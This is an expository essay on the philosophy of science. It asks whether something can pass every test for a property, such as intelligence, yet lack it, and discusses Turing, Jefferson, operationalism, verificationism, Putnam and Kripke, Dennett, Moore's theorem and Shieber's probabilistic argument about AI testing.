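# Can Science Say That Something Passes Every Test for a Property Yet Lacks It?

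## The claim that something passes every test but lacks the property

Scientists decide what a thing is by testing it. They classify a metal as gold, or a patient as diabetic, based on results that other people can check. But people sometimes claim that a thing passes every test for a property and still lacks it. Today they mostly make this claim about artificial intelligence (AI), saying that a machine appears intelligent but is not really intelligent.

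Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google who founded its research group Paradigms of Intelligence, thinks scientists should be wary of any such claim. In *What is Intelligence?* (2025), he describes it as saying that something appears to be X on "every test we can devise" and yet is really Y, and he asks how anyone could justify that "without leaving the realm of science altogether" and entering the realm of faith.

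The thought came to him in 2021, when he was staying up late to chat with LaMDA, a Google program trained on a huge body of text to predict the next word. He asked it whether it was a philosophical zombie, an imagined being that behaves like a person but has no inner life. The program generated a denial and, when he pressed the point, a reply that he could not prove he wasn't one either.

Agüera y Arcas puts his warning as a rhetorical question, and the argument behind it can be filled in as follows. A scientist has reason to believe that a thing is Y rather than X only if some test comes out differently for Ys than for Xs. If the thing has come out as X on every test, no result supports the belief that it is Y, so that belief must come from somewhere other than science.

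He does not say that the models of 2025 met the condition, and he grants that they fell below the median person on some tests and failed at planning and logic tasks that most people find easy. In a 2026 interview with MIT's Poggio Lab, he called the models "jagged" but found it confusing that anyone would deny that they have general intelligence. The warning is a rule about inference, so readers can assess it without settling how good any particular model is.

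### Sameness of function

The warning rests on a view of what intelligence is. Agüera y Arcas thinks of it in terms of functions, and he takes the notion from mathematics. A function pairs each input with an output, and two functions are the same if their outputs match for the same inputs:

f = g if and only if f(x) = g(x) for every input x.

A function doesn't depend on the method used to compute it. Suppose one clerk adds the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the product. Both get 5,050, and they would agree for any other positive whole number in place of 100, so they compute the same function.

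In an essay for Long Now, Agüera y Arcas (2025) traces the idea to Alan Turing, who showed in 1936 that a single universal machine can compute whatever any other computing machine computes, given a description of that machine. If intelligence is a matter of function, he concludes, "imitation is the real thing". His book gives the example of an artificial kidney made from carbon nanotubes. A patient who needs a transplant cares whether the device does a kidney's work, not what it is made of.

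Functionalism, the corresponding view of the mind, holds that a state's causal role makes it the mental state it is. On this view, pain is the state that injury causes and that causes wincing, worry and a wish for it to stop, so anything with a state in that role is in pain, whether it is made of nerve cells or silicon.

A mental state's functional role includes its effects on other inner states as well as on behaviour, so a functionalist can consistently say that two systems with matching outputs differ mentally. One of them might look up each answer in a stored list. Agüera y Arcas denies that the functional view treats people as "black boxes", and he places experience in functional relationships within the brain and body. But his rule for when two functions are equal is based only on inputs and outputs. To hold both positions, he has to apply the rule to a system's parts as well as to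 the whole, and checking the parts requires looking inside the system.

For some abilities, passing every test seems to be enough to show that something has the ability. An animal that walks into a forest and eats only the fruit has recognised the fruit, and Agüera y Arcas remarks that nobody talks about "fruit zombies" that pick it without recognising it. The critics argue that something might pass every test for intelligence, or at least for thought, and still lack it.

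### Jefferson's lecture and Turing's reply

Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at the University of Manchester, made that point in a lecture to the Royal College of Surgeons on 9 June 1949. *Clockwork Automata, Artificial Intelligence, and Why the Body of the Author Matters* (Crosthwaite, 2011) quotes the central passage. Jefferson would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet or compose a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and also know that it had written it. He said that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused. It could at most "artificially signal" these feelings, which he thought "an easy contrivance".

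The word "because" makes Jefferson's condition about how the sonnet came about, so a good sonnet alone would not have satisfied him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, the passage mixes several ideas: that only the machine itself could be certain that it thinks, that a mind needs self-consciousness, and that there is no intellect without desires and emotions. In a 1960 postscript to the lecture, titled *The mind of mechanical man*, Jefferson called the lecture "a protest against jumping to conclusions".

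Turing also worked at Manchester. Jefferson gave him an offprint of the lecture, which Turing read and marked in pencil. Gonçalves's *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) counts this among the events that led to Turing's paper of the following year, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The paper replaced the question of whether machines can think with a question about a game. An interrogator puts typed questions to two hidden players, a person and a machine, and has to say which is which. The machine's task is to mislead the interrogator, and the person's is to help. Turing asked whether some imaginable digital computer would do well in this game.

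Turing answered Jefferson under the heading "The Argument from Consciousness". He argued that, taken to its extreme, Jefferson's view means that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to be sure a man thinks is to be that man. Each person would then be entitled to believe only in their own mind. Turing observed that instead of continuing to argue about this, people usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

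Turing next imagined an oral examination of the sonnet-writing machine. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Teachers use such questions to find out whether a pupil has understood something or learnt it "parrot fashion". If the answers stayed that good, Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call the machine "an easy contrivance". He took the phrase to cover devices such as a recording of someone reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it on. So Turing accepted that a machine can produce the right words without understanding them, but he thought sustained questioning would expose the lack of understanding.

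This argument for equal treatment works well against someone who demands certainty about machines but not about people. It is weaker against someone who asks only for good evidence, because people have evidence about one another besides conversation. Agüera y Arcas himself describes how a person looks in the mirror, sees a likeness to others, and makes a pretty good guess that they have similar experiences. That guess draws on having similar bodies. Wolfe Mays, another Manchester colleague, made a related objection in *Can Machines Think*. He wrote that if a machine produced the words "I feel toothache", we might suppose there was a gramophone record inside.

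Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher who has studied Turing's radio scripts, defends him in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. She points out that nobody examines a friend's brain under a microscope before granting that the friend thinks, because everyday contact is enough. That is true, but people who make this judgment already know that their friend is human.

### What Turing claimed

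Agüera y Arcas reads Turing as concluding that nobody could justifiably separate appearing intelligent under questioning from being intelligent, and that sustained, successful imitation "was the real thing". The first claim is fairly close to Turing's 1950 paper, but the second goes beyond it.

Turing called the question whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but added that one could not altogether abandon it, since people would disagree about whether his substitute was a fair one. He allowed that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still play the game badly. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, therefore takes success in the game to be, for Turing, a sufficient but not a necessary condition for thinking, and so not a definition of it. In a 1952 BBC discussion with Jefferson and others, Turing said, "I don't want to give a definition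 of thinking". He also said there that whether a machine could pass was not the same question as whether machines think, but was near enough for the purpose. He would have had no reason to distinguish the two questions if he had believed that imitation is thinking. He was more cautious still about consciousness, granting that there was a mystery about it and denying only that one had to solve it before answering his question.

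The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours treating a pass on the Turing test as probabilistic evidence. Success in many long sessions against skilled interrogators should raise confidence that the machine is intelligent, and later evidence can lower it again. In an example from the philosopher James Moor, a machine passes, but it later turns out that a person was operating it by remote control. On this reading, "it passed, but it does not think" is an ordinary claim that an investigator could support.

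Another reading of Turing gives Agüera y Arcas more support. In a 1948 report, Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept" and wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Proudfoot's *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022) builds on this remark a criterion under which a computer thinks if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an imitation game with no limit on topics. Appearance under the right conditions then settles whether the computer thinks, much as some philosophers hold that it settles what colour something is. But this depends on something special about the concept of intelligence, so it does not support a general rule for scientists about X and Y.

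One remark in the 1950 paper counts against such a rule. Turing describes computers with a random element, which throw a die or use some electronic equivalent. He notes that observing a machine will not normally show whether it has one, because a machine that bases its choices on the digits of π produces a similar effect. The two machines look alike from outside, but only one has a random element. An observer who suspected π could calculate its digits in advance and compare them with the machine's output. A fair ten-sided die would match the next n digits with probability 1/10ⁿ, which is one in a million for six digits. But no run of outputs could prove that the other machine was throwing a die, because for any finite string of digits, some rule generates it. The observer would have to look inside, and Turing treats what they would find there as a matter of fact.

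### Four readings of "every test"

Whether the disputed claim is respectable depends on what "every test" covers and on the standard used to judge the claim. One can ask whether it is coherent (describes a situation without contradicting itself), whether anyone could test it, and whether anyone could be justified in believing it. Meeting one of these standards does not guarantee meeting the others.

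Fool's gold is the mineral pyrite, a yellow compound of iron and sulphur with a metallic shine. Suppose a prospector picks a shiny yellow lump out of a stream, and her companion says that it passes every test for gold but is not gold.

He may mean the *tests run so far*, the finite set that someone has actually carried out. Up to now that is one look. His claim is coherent, and she can test it in a minute: pyrite leaves a greenish-black streak on unglazed porcelain and shatters under a hammer, while gold leaves a yellow streak and flattens. He can even be justified before she reaches for the hammer. Suppose earlier prospectors found that 99 in every 100 lumps from this stream were pyrite, and that the two minerals look equally golden. Then the look of the lump leaves the odds where they were:

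P(pyrite | golden look) = (0.99 × 1) / (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1) = 0.99.

The lump has passed the only test anyone has given it, but tests on other lumps give the companion excellent reason to think it is not gold. The argument behind Agüera y Arcas's warning left out this kind of evidence.

*Feasible tests* are those that someone with limited time, computing power and access could carry out. A prospector with a hammer can carry out a test that pyrite fails, so the companion is wrong to say that it passes them all. If the lump is in a locked museum case, a visitor can only look at it, so it passes every test that is feasible for the visitor. The claim that the lump is not gold is still coherent. The curator has the key and can test the claim, and the visitor can reasonably believe it because of the label.

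*All behavioural tests* means every possible test that looks only at a system's outputs in response to inputs. A lump's outputs are its responses to scratching, heating, acid and weighing. Pyrite fails some of these tests too, since its density is about 5 grams per cubic centimetre and gold's is 19.3. The companion needs an imaginary fool's gold that responds to everything as gold does but has different atoms. This description involves no contradiction, because chemists define gold as the element with 79 protons in each atom. Someone who could examine the atoms directly could test the claim and then have good reason to believe it. No such substance exists in real chemistry, because the atoms determine the responses. Answers to questions narrow down what produced them much less than a lump's responses do, as the two clerks with their 5,050 show.

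*All tests of any kind* covers every possible observation of a system, including its inner workings, its history and its material. On this reading, the lump has 79 protons in every atom and matches gold in every observation that anyone could ever make. If the companion still denies that it is gold, it is hard to see what he means. No observation could test or justify his claim, so the charge that he holds it on faith is fair. Whether the claim is false or meaningless depends on whether a word like "gold" can mean more than the observations that go with it.

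"Every test we can devise" most naturally means every feasible test, including any that examine the machine's inner workings. The rule about functions requires more, because outputs must match for every input, and nobody has tested anything as complicated as a mind on every input. The charge of faith holds without exception only if the phrase covers all tests of any kind. The warning still has some force on the narrower readings, because a person who says that a machine only appears intelligent should offer some evidence beyond the tests it has passed, such as its inner workings, its history or the record of similar machines.

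Jefferson's claim is harder to classify. *The Annotation Game* (Harnad, 2008), a commentary on Turing's paper, describes a series of increasingly demanding tests for minds. At T2, a machine is indistinguishable from a person in written conversation, to anyone and for a lifetime. T3 adds everything a person can do with a body, T4 adds internal structure and function, and T5 requires a match down to the last molecule. Five minutes of Turing's game is a small sample of T2. The machine Jefferson had in mind would write the sonnet, and might pass T2, without the thoughts and emotions that should have caused the sonnet. If by "felt" he meant something that brains do, a neurologist could look for its counterpart at T4. If he would have denied feeling even to a T5 duplicate of himself, no observation by anyone else could have supported him.

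## Whether a property can mean more than its tests

The harshest charge against the claim is that it contradicts itself. Suppose that the tests for X give the word "X" its meaning, so that calling a thing X amounts to saying that it would pass them. Write X(a) for "a is X" and T(a) for "a would pass every test for X". The argument then takes three lines:

X(a) means the same as T(a).
The claim is: T(a) and not X(a).
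So the claim means: T(a) and not T(a).

Making the claim is like reporting that a boxer has won all her fights but isn't unbeaten. No discovery about the boxer could make that report true. The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to keep the claim has to reject the premise about meaning. Some scientists have accepted that premise. The psychologist Edwin Boring, for example, wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test.

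### Bridgman's measuring rod

Percy Bridgman, a physicist at Harvard, gave the premise its best-known defence. His laboratory reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had produced before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), every existing gauge broke down at those pressures, and he had to invent new measures before he could say what pressure he had reached. He also learned from Einstein. Physicists had assumed that two distant events either happen at the same time or don't, without asking how anyone would find out. Einstein specified a procedure for finding out, and its result depended on how the observer was moving.

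Bridgman (1927), in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, concluded that a concept is synonymous with its "corresponding set of operations". On this view, called operationalism, a scientific concept means no more than the procedure used to measure it. Someone measuring the length of a house lot lays a rod along it end over end and counts. A surveyor measuring a large estate sights along beams of light and calculates the length from angles. Bridgman held that these procedures define two concepts, which strictly should have two names. Physicists keep one name because the results agree as far as anyone can tell.

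Bridgman used the same idea to dismiss questions. The mathematician W. K. Clifford had asked whether everything might be changing size together as the solar system moves through space. Bridgman called the question meaningless because measuring rods would change size too, so no measurement could detect the change.

An operationalist about intelligence would dismiss the disputed claim in the same way. The philosopher Ned Block points out in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that if "intelligent" means "passes the Turing test", it is absurd to ask whether a machine that passes is really intelligent, or whether a machine that failed did so for some irrelevant reason. A machine that failed because of a broken keyboard would be unintelligent by definition. Block objects that the operationalist declares one measuring instrument infallible.

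Scientists don't treat their instruments that way. In the eighteenth century the potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to measure the temperature of his kilns, which were hot enough to boil mercury and melt glass. He based a scale on how much pieces of clay shrank in the heat, and later used the expansion of silver to convert it to Fahrenheit. It gave 21,877°F for one of his furnaces. The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected that silver melts very soon after it reaches a bright red heat, as chemists had learnt from ruining silver crucibles. But on Wedgwood's scale, silver's melting point was four and a half times the temperature of a full red heat. Daniell could see nothing in the fuel or the draught that would explain such a jump, so he rejected the readings.

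An operationalist has trouble describing what Daniell did, because if the temperature of a kiln is whatever the clay indicates, the clay cannot be wrong. The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out that a strict operationalist has no reason to ask whether any method of measurement is valid. Bridgman could reply that clay temperature and mercury temperature are different concepts. But fire heats things in both instruments' ranges, and hot things left in cold air cool through both. These connections gave Wedgwood and his critics good reason to think they were arguing about one quantity. The philosopher Carl Hempel added in 1966 that a new concept for every instrument would give science endless temperatures and lengths, with no simple laws to connect them.

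Even Bridgman's account of the rod has this problem. He tells the physicist to correct for the rod's temperature, its distortion under gravity and magnetism. A correction makes sense only if the uncorrected rod can give the wrong length, so length can't simply be whatever the rod reads. Bridgman could define length by the corrected procedure, but he would then need to say why that procedure is better than the uncorrected one. By 1938 he had conceded that equating meanings with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context".

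### Carnap's burnt match

The argument from meaning might do better if a word could have many tests. Rudolf Carnap worked out how this might go. He belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who wanted to tie every factual statement to observation. Carnap (1936), in *Testability and Meaning*, began with a definition of "soluble in water" that looks right and fails. Let W(x,t) mean that x enters water at time t, D(x,t) that x dissolves at t, and S(x) that x is soluble:

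S(x) ↔ ∀t [W(x,t) → D(x,t)]

In words, x is soluble if and only if it dissolves whenever it enters water. By this definition, a wooden match that burnt up yesterday without ever touching water counts as soluble. In the logic Carnap used, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. W(x,t) is false for the match at every time, so the right-hand side is true. Hempel later noticed that a thermometer-based definition of temperature fails in the same way, since it assigns every temperature at once to an object that no thermometer is touching.

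Carnap replaced the definition with what he called a reduction sentence:

∀x ∀t [W(x,t) → (S(x) ↔ D(x,t))]

This means that if x enters water at t, then x is soluble if and only if it dissolves at t. A sugar lump that enters water and dissolves is soluble, and a marble that doesn't dissolve is not. For the match, W(x,t) is false, so the whole sentence is true whether the match is soluble or not, and it doesn't determine which. Carnap filled this gap with a law: two bodies of the same substance are either both soluble or both insoluble. Other pieces of wood have failed to dissolve, so the match is insoluble. But if nobody has ever put any sample of a substance in water, neither "soluble" nor "not soluble" applies to it. Further laws could extend the word to more cases, and Carnap thought that each extension was partly a decision about how to use it.

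A word can have several reduction sentences. Physicists can measure an electric current by the heat in the wire, the swing of a magnetic needle, or the silver or hydrogen that the current releases from a liquid. Together, the sentences for these methods imply that a given swing of the needle goes with a given rate of silver release, and an experiment could refute that. If the two measurements conflicted, physicists would have to give up one of the sentences, and they might choose the one for the needle. So Carnap can explain how physicists use one instrument to correct another, which Bridgman could not. His explanation also weakens the argument from meaning, because if physicists can drop any one of the tests and still be talking about current, then no single test gives the meaning of "current".

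The gap for untested things is hard to accept. Most people would say that a new powder is already soluble or insoluble, and that putting it in water shows which. Hempel (1950), in *The Empiricist Criterion of Meaning*, lists "intelligent" with "magnetic" and "electrically charged" as words of this kind. If a reduction sentence gave "intelligent" its meaning, a visitor from another planet would be neither intelligent nor unintelligent until someone tested it.

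The obvious repair is to say that a soluble thing is one that *would* dissolve if it were in water. Hempel objected in 1950 that nobody had a satisfactory theory of such conditionals, though Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis have since developed influential ones. The repair also raises the question of what makes it true that an untested powder would dissolve. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought that such properties need no underlying basis, because to call a glass brittle is only to say that it breaks easily. A chemist will answer that the powder would dissolve because of how its particles hold together. If the chemist is right, calling the powder soluble draws attention to something that was there before any test revealed it.

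### Ayer's principle and Church's proof

A. J. Ayer's *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) made a related case about whole statements. It argued for verificationism, the view that a factual statement has meaning only if some possible observation would bear on its truth. The University of Notre Dame's *Verificationism* (2011), a set of course notes, quotes Ayer's examples. In 1936 nobody could look at the far side of the moon, but everyone knew what observation would settle whether it had mountains, so the question had meaning. Ayer could not conceive of any observation that would settle whether "the Absolute enters into, but is itself incapable of, evolution and progress", so he concluded that this sentence was nonsense rather than false.

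Among the statements that pass, Carnap distinguished those that are only confirmable from those that are also testable. A statement is confirmable if we know what observations would support it, and testable if we also know how to bring those observations about. In 1936, statements about the far side of the moon were confirmable but not yet testable.

Ayer's principle rules out fewer versions of the disputed claim than operationalism does. If someone says that a machine passes all behavioural tests but lacks intelligence because of how it works inside, examining its insides would give evidence for or against the claim, so the claim is meaningful under the principle. It is meaningless only if "every test" includes all tests of any kind.

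Even that verdict requires an exact account of when an observation bears on a statement, and nobody managed to give one. Ayer could not require conclusive proof, because no finite number of observations proves that arsenic is always poisonous. He could not require conclusive disproof either, because no finite number of observations refutes "There is at least one red swan". He therefore required only that the statement, together with some other premises, entail an observation that those premises don't entail by themselves. But he put no limit on the premises, so any sentence can pass. For example, "The Absolute is lazy", together with "If the Absolute is lazy, then this is red", entails "This is red".

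In his second edition of 1946, Ayer limited the extra premises. A statement is directly verifiable if it reports an observation, or if adding it to some observation reports makes a further one follow. Apart from truths of logic or definition, only statements that had already qualified could serve as premises for others. The logician Alonzo Church (1949), in *Alfred Jules Ayer, Language, Truth and Logic*, a two-page review, showed that the new version still let everything in. His proof needs three observation reports, none of which entails another. Let p be "The kettle is hot", q "The cat is asleep" and r "The door is open", and let N be "The Absolute is lazy". Church's trick is to build this compound:

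C = (¬p ∧ q) ∨ (r ∧ ¬N)

C is the sentence "Either the kettle is not hot and the cat is asleep, or the door is open and the Absolute is not lazy", and N is "The Absolute is lazy". If the kettle is hot, the left half of C is false, so the door must be open. That does not follow from the hot kettle alone, so C is directly verifiable and Ayer has to admit it as a premise. Adding N to C rules out the right half, so the cat must be asleep. If C alone does not entail that the cat is asleep, N counts as meaningful, because adding it yields a new observation. If C alone does entail it, so does the right half of C. In that case, "The Absolute is not lazy" and the report that the door is open together entail that the cat is asleep, which the report alone does not, so the denial of N is directly verifiable and counts as meaningful.

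Hempel concluded that any criterion of this type would be "too restrictive or too inclusive, or both". He also attacked the idea behind the criteria. The hypothesis that the germ causing tuberculosis is rod-shaped does not by itself entail that anyone will see rods in a microscope. That prediction also requires a theory of how microscopes work. So a scientist cannot work out what a hypothesis means from a list of observations that it entails by itself, and Hempel said that scientific statements have a "surplus meaning" beyond the relevant observation reports. He conceded that the criterion itself was a proposal about how to use the word "meaningful", neither true nor false, which means a person can reject it without contradicting himself.

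The principle may be partly right even though attempts to state it exactly have failed, and Hempel and Carnap both continued to think that meaning and evidence are closely connected. But nobody can use a rule that counts every sentence as meaningful to show that a particular sentence is meaningless.

Karl Popper used testability to distinguish empirical science from other claims, never to decide what has meaning. In 1934 he proposed that a claim belongs to empirical science only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. "A unicorn exists somewhere, at some time" is not falsifiable, because no search could rule out a unicorn at some other place or time. The claim is still either true or false, and finding one unicorn would prove it true. The ancient Greek doctrine that everything consists of atoms was untestable for some two thousand years but was meaningful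 throughout. Hempel identified a problem with Popper's criterion. "All swans are white and the Absolute is perfect" is falsifiable, since one black swan would refute it, so a metaphysical statement can qualify as science when it is joined to a testable one.

Agüera y Arcas's warning fits Popper's view better than Ayer's. He accuses people who make the claim of leaving science, and Popper held that a statement outside science can still be true.

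### Pain, polio and gold

In *Brains and Behavior* (1963), Hilary Putnam attacked the premise about meaning by imagining people who have trained themselves never to wince, cry out or complain. They feel pain as badly as anyone else, but they have suppressed even the disposition to show it or talk about it. This description seems to make sense, and if it does, "is in pain" cannot mean "is disposed to behave in certain ways". Block retells the story and notes that, conversely, a perfect pretender could have every disposition to pain behaviour and feel no pain.

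Putnam compared pain with a disease. Doctors first recognised polio by its symptoms. Once they had discovered the virus that causes it, they would say that a patient with all the symptoms but no virus did not have polio. They would still mean the same disease by "polio", because they had always used the symptoms as signs of an underlying condition.

In the 1970s Putnam and Saul Kripke extended this account to words for substances. On their view, people fix what "gold" refers to by pointing at samples, and the word then covers whatever shares the samples' underlying nature, which chemists later found in the atoms. Putnam imagined a piece of metal that Archimedes could not have distinguished from gold by any test available in ancient Greece. If it had a different composition, Archimedes would have been wrong to call it gold, and a modern chemist could have shown him why. Kripke imagined people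 discovering that gold had only looked yellow because of an optical illusion and was really blue. They would conclude that gold is blue, not that there is no gold. So the familiar tests help people find gold, but the word does not mean "whatever passes them".

### The verificationist's best reply

A verificationist can accept all of these stories but point out that each storyteller says what the hidden difference is. The polio patient has a virus, and the impostor metal has the wrong atoms. Putnam imagined scientists learning to read his silent sufferers' thoughts from their brain waves. None of these is a case in which every possible observation matches and a difference remains. So they show that a word can mean more than its usual tests, but leave open whether it can mean more than all possible tests. Hempel (1976), in *Empiricist criteria of cognitive significance*, recalls the pragmatists'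 maxim that "a difference must make a difference to be a difference".

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a mild verificationism. He asked people who assert a difference to say what it consists in, rather than offering a formula for sorting sentences. His *Consciousness Explained* (1991) describes a man who sees a woman run past and a moment later wrongly remembers her wearing glasses, because he has confused her with someone else. On one account, he consciously saw her without glasses, and a false memory then replaced the true one. On the other, his brain added the glasses before he was conscious of her at all. The man reports the same thing either way. Dennett argued that supporters of the two accounts could agree about every event in the brain, including when and where the mistake entered, and would then have nothing left to disagree about, even if they thought they did.

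The force of this demand depends on how much detail it requires. If a person had to name a test before asserting a difference, Archimedes could not have suspected that two yellow metals differed inside, and chemistry makes progress through such suspicions. But he could have said that one metal might be made of different stuff from the other, a thin account that would still help an investigator decide where to look. In the case of the glasses, Dennett's opponents can also answer that the difference consists in what the man experienced at the time. Dennett thinks this answer is empty, but he has to argue for that, because a bare demand for an account doesn't rule it out. The demand shifts the burden of proof to the person who asserts the difference, but it doesn't show that the person is wrong.

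### A cold or fluent Italian

Whether these lessons carry over to machines depends on what kind of word "intelligent" is. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) contrasts two models of intelligence. People who deny that the Turing test is enough think intelligence is like a bad cold. A boy can cough, complain and stay in bed without being ill, because a cold needs a germ. The test's supporters think intelligence is like fluency in Italian, where, as Shieber puts it, "the symptoms *are* the fluency". If Pietro has chatted in perfect Italian for an hour, it would be silly to say that he is only faking fluency to win a scholarship for Italian speakers.

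Dennett takes the second side, calling the test "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking". The deniers disagree about what the germ is. Shieber's list includes the ability of thoughts to be about things (John Searle), semantics (Donald Davidson), flexible behaviour (Keith Gunderson) and rich information processing (Block). Their disagreement is some evidence that the word doesn't already name one hidden thing, but it is weak evidence, because doctors also disagreed about the causes of diseases before they found the germs.

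Fluency is not quite as observable as the example suggests. If a friend fed Pietro his lines through an earpiece, he could speak perfect Italian for an hour without being fluent, like the remote-controlled machine in James Moor's example. To call Pietro fluent is to say that the ability is his own and that it would hold up in conversations he hasn't had. An hour of talk is good evidence of this, but it is only a sample. Shieber accepts the point for intelligence. He grants that anyone who tests for a capacity, rather than a single performance, has arguably already given up a purely behavioural view.

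The comparison with gold works because all samples of gold share one underlying nature, but samples of some other substances don't. Jade turned out to be two minerals with different chemistry, and jewellers kept calling both jade. An octopus has most of its nerve cells in its arms, and biologists who watch it open jars call it intelligent without first checking that it solves problems as people do. If intelligence were like gold, they ought to check first. They seem to care more about what the octopus can do and whether it works out the solution itself.

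People also use "intelligence" in more than one sense. Shieber imagines a pupil with top marks whose friend says he isn't really intelligent and is only faking it to get into a good school. That sounds ridiculous, and in the sense we use to rank pupils, intelligence is clearly like fluency. The Turing test concerns another sense, the possession of thought or reason. Jefferson's requirement that a sonnet come from felt emotions makes intelligence more like pain, which a good enough actor can fake. Block finds it much harder to see how something unintelligent could perfectly fake intelligence, though he describes a machine that he thinks does.

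The argument from meaning works for words that people define by a test. An IQ score, for example, is whatever result the test gives, so anyone who scores 130 has a score of 130. The argument doesn't work for "intelligent", because people correct the tests for intelligence and argue about whether they are good ones. In the dispute about machines, it still leaves Dennett's demand that a critic who says a machine passes every test but isn't intelligent must explain what the machine lacks, in enough detail that someone could recognise the lack on finding it. A critic could meet that demand by saying that a person inside is typing the answers, but not by saying only that the machine "just isn't the real thing".

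## When the tests are too few or too weak

A critic who says that a machine has passed every test but isn't intelligent can easily meet Dennett's demand if the machine would fail a further test. The critic can point to that test and say what it would reveal. The testers may have missed it because they ran too few tests or because it takes more computing power than they have. Either way, the claim is clearly coherent. Mathematicians have used machines and strings of digits, which are much simpler than minds, to work out how far such a claim can be tested.

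### Moore's machines

In 1956 the mathematician Edward F. Moore asked what an experimenter can learn about a sealed machine by giving it inputs and recording its outputs. The machine has a finite number of internal states, and its current state and the next input determine its output and the state it enters. Fields (2012), in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*, restates Moore's answer that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would have given the same results in that experiment but would behave differently in another.

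Two boxes show why. Box A has two buttons and a lamp that flashes green at every press. Box B looks the same, but its lamp flashes green for the first n presses, whichever buttons are pressed, and red after that. The boxes therefore respond identically to every sequence of up to n presses. If n is 20, an experimenter could try all 2,097,150 such sequences, resetting the box before each one, and still not know which box it was, although any sequence of 21 presses would distinguish them.

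The same method works for any machine S. If the longest input sequence in the experiment has length n, we can build a second machine that contains a copy of S and a counter, gives S's outputs for n steps, and gives a different output at step n + 1. The second machine would have produced the same results as S in the experiment, and one with a larger counter would do the same in a longer experiment.

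Moore's theorem applies to a completely unknown machine, but an experimenter who knows a limit on the number of states can learn more. Box B has to count to n, which takes n + 1 states, whereas box A needs only one. In general, if two machines with at most m states each behave differently, they do so on some sequence of at most 2m − 1 inputs. If the experimenter knows that a box has at most m states, she can therefore try every sequence of 2m − 1 inputs, with a reset before each, and work out how the box would respond to any input sequence of any length. She still won't know how it is built, because machines with different insides can be behaviourally equivalent, meaning they give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs.

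The number of sequences grows very fast with the number of states. For a two-button box with at most 10 states, it is 2^19, or 524,288. For at most 100 states, it is 2^199, or about 8 × 10^59. Cleverer methods need far fewer tests for some machines, but not for all. A box could work like a combination lock, flashing red only if someone enters one particular sequence of 100 presses straight after a reset, and green otherwise. This box needs just 101 states, but there are 2^100 possible combinations, about 1.3 × 10^30, and each wrong attempt rules out only one. A known limit on the number of states makes the search finite, but it may still be far too long to finish.

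The experimenter also can't discover the limit by pressing buttons. Fields points out that observations can establish a minimum number of states for a system, but never a maximum. Someone who presses the left button 1,001 times and sees the first red flash on the last press knows that the box has at least 1,001 states. To learn that it has no more, she would have to open it, ask its maker, or rely on a physical limit on storage, as Shieber does in his argument against machines that look up stored answers.

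As Fields says, scientists can still suppose that a system has only the states they have seen, and test that supposition, but they can't treat it as an established fact. The theorem also gives little support to the claim that a box that has flashed green 20 times is really a B. One more press would test the claim, but 20 green flashes are no reason to expect red at press 21 rather than at press 5,000 or never. Someone who believes the box is a B needs other evidence, such as knowing that the factory mostly makes Bs.

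### Shieber's random questions

Moore's experimenter wants to know how the machine responds to every input, whereas Shieber asks only whether a system has a general ability, and he accepts a small risk of error. He compares the problem to throwing darts at random at a black board with one red region. If 75 of 100 darts land in the red, the region very probably covers at least half the board, even though the darts have touched only 100 points.

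Suppose a tester draws k questions at random from a pool, each draw independent of the others. Call a system weak if it would answer fewer than half the questions in the pool correctly. Shieber uses a standard result called the Chernoff bound to show that

P(a weak system answers more than 75% of the k questions correctly) < e^(−k/16).

The formula comes from counting wrong answers. A weak system gets more than k/2 questions wrong on average, and to score above 75% it must get fewer than k/4 wrong. According to the Chernoff bound, the chance that a count with average μ is below μ/2 is less than e^(−μ/8). Substituting k/2 for μ gives e^(−k/16).

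| Number of questions (k) | k/16 | The chance that a weak system passes is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.25 | 1 in 518 |
| 300 | 18.75 | 1 in 139 million |
| 1,000 | 62.5 | 1 in 1.4 × 10^27 |

Shieber's paper gives a risk of 1 in 10^10 for 300 questions, which doesn't follow from his formula. The error doesn't weaken his argument, because the formula greatly overstates the risk. Wassily Hoeffding's sharper 1963 inequality gives e^(−k/8) for k questions, which is about 1 in 2 × 10^16 for 300.

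These are the chances that a weak system will pass, which are easily confused with the chance that a system that has passed is weak. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 systems submitted for testing are weak, that the one strong system always passes, and that weak systems pass a 100-question test as often as the formula allows. About two weak systems will then pass for every strong one, so a system that has passed is still more likely to be weak than strong. With 300 questions, only one weak system passes for about every 139,000 strong ones. A longer test can therefore make up for a high share of weak systems among those submitted, but the tester has to take that share into account when choosing the test's length.

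Random sampling also requires a pool to draw from. Shieber's pool is the space of all possible sequences of verbal stimuli, which he says may be infinite, and nobody can draw from an infinite pool with an equal chance of picking each item. If the tester restricts the pool to strings of 500 characters, nearly every draw will be gibberish. She has to choose a pool of sensible questions, and her result then applies to that pool. Human judges follow up a suspicious answer with a harder question instead of drawing at random. Shieber notes that in theory this can lead to far fewer errors. It probably does, but the formula no longer measures the risk of error when the questions aren't drawn at random.

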